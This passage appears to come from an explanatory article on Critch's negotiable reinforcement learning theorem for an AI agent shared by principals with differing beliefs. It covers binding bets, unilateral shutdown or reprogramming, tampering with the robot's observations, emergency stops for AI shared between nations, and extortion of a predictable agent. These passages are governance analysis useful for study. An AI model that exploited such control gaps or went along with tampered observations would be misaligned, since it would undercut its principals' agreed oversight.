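With three or more principals, two may do better by building their own agent. Treutlein shows that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable in this way. In some cases no bargain that improves on everyone's independent choices is stable, because two parties who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

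### Holding the parties to the agreement

Alice and Bob may both sincerely want the original bet, from which each expects 27 units, and still not want to honor it after losing. If the robot reports a green cake, for example, Alice would rather split it. If either of them can cancel the agreement at that point and have the cake split, the loser will always do so and both will get 20. Each can therefore expect the extra 7 units only if neither can cancel. In a longer task, a principal who has lost most of her weight, like the losing principal on the frozen lake, has the same reason to withdraw.

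As long as the two parties learn only what the robot learns, they will not both want to renegotiate, because the robot's plan remains Pareto-optimal by their updated beliefs while both still have positive weight. The danger is that one party will act alone. If the parties learn things the robot does not know, or change their minds by thinking, both may prefer a new agreement, although expecting to renegotiate would weaken the original bets.

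A principal who keeps her original beliefs after losing may be less likely to leave than one who revises them. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day, and green cakes have outnumbered red ones by four. If Alice still thinks each new cake is 90 per cent likely to be red, she expects red to gain an average of 0.8 cakes a day on green and catch up in about five days. A principal who had revised her view of the baker would expect to keep losing.

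To make the bets binding, Alice and Bob would need several safeguards:

- Neither can switch off or reprogram the robot without the other's consent.
- Each can check that it follows the policy they chose.
- Neither can seize the cake, or destroy it and so extract a better deal by threatening to.
- Neither can tamper with what the robot sees, because Alice would gain 30 units by painting a green cake red.

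A couple might get some of this from a contract and a court. Two nations sharing a powerful AI system have no court that could force them to comply. They would also want a way to stop the system if it malfunctioned, and a nation that can stop it without the other's consent can also escape a bet it has lost. Requiring both to agree, or giving the decision to a third party they trust, would reduce this problem but make an emergency stop slower.

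If full commitment is impossible, the agreement can limit losses so that the loser has no reason to leave. Suppose the loser can grab a slice worth 5 before the robot divides the cake. The robot could promise to wait until the chance to grab a slice has passed, then draw at random, splitting the cake with probability 1/4 and otherwise giving it all to the winner. The loser then expects 5 from staying, the same as from grabbing the slice, and the winner expects 27.5. Beforehand, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 27.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 25.25. This is less than the 27 they could expect if they could bind themselves, but more than the 20 they would each get from a certain split.

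Filan suggested that an AI that rewarded people for knowing things would also reward insider trading or fooling others, and so would not be stable. Critch agreed, and added that the work on negotiable reinforcement learning does not really address the problem.

### Other limits and later work

People find it very hard to write down their own utility functions, so Critch suggests that a machine could learn them through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot is uncertain what a person wants and the person can teach it. A robot shared by several people would need a version in which the people teaching it also compete for its help.

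The theorem also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, but real machines are part of the world, and others may copy or simulate them. Someone who can predict exactly how an agent will respond to a threat may be able to extort concessions from it. Critch warns that principals could unwittingly choose a policy with this weakness.

Critch said in 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest in the theorem but that there had been no flurry of follow-up work. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applies the theorem to an AI system with several principals or tests it on one. Some recent papers deal with related problems. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies how a mechanism can use confidential reports and recommendations to coordinate several AI agents that have private information and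 may hold different beliefs. The theorem instead concerns differing beliefs among principals who share one agent. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) does have several principals and one agent, but each principal offers the agent a separate contract and the agent chooses what suits it best. Critch's agent has no interests of its own and follows a policy that the principals chose together.
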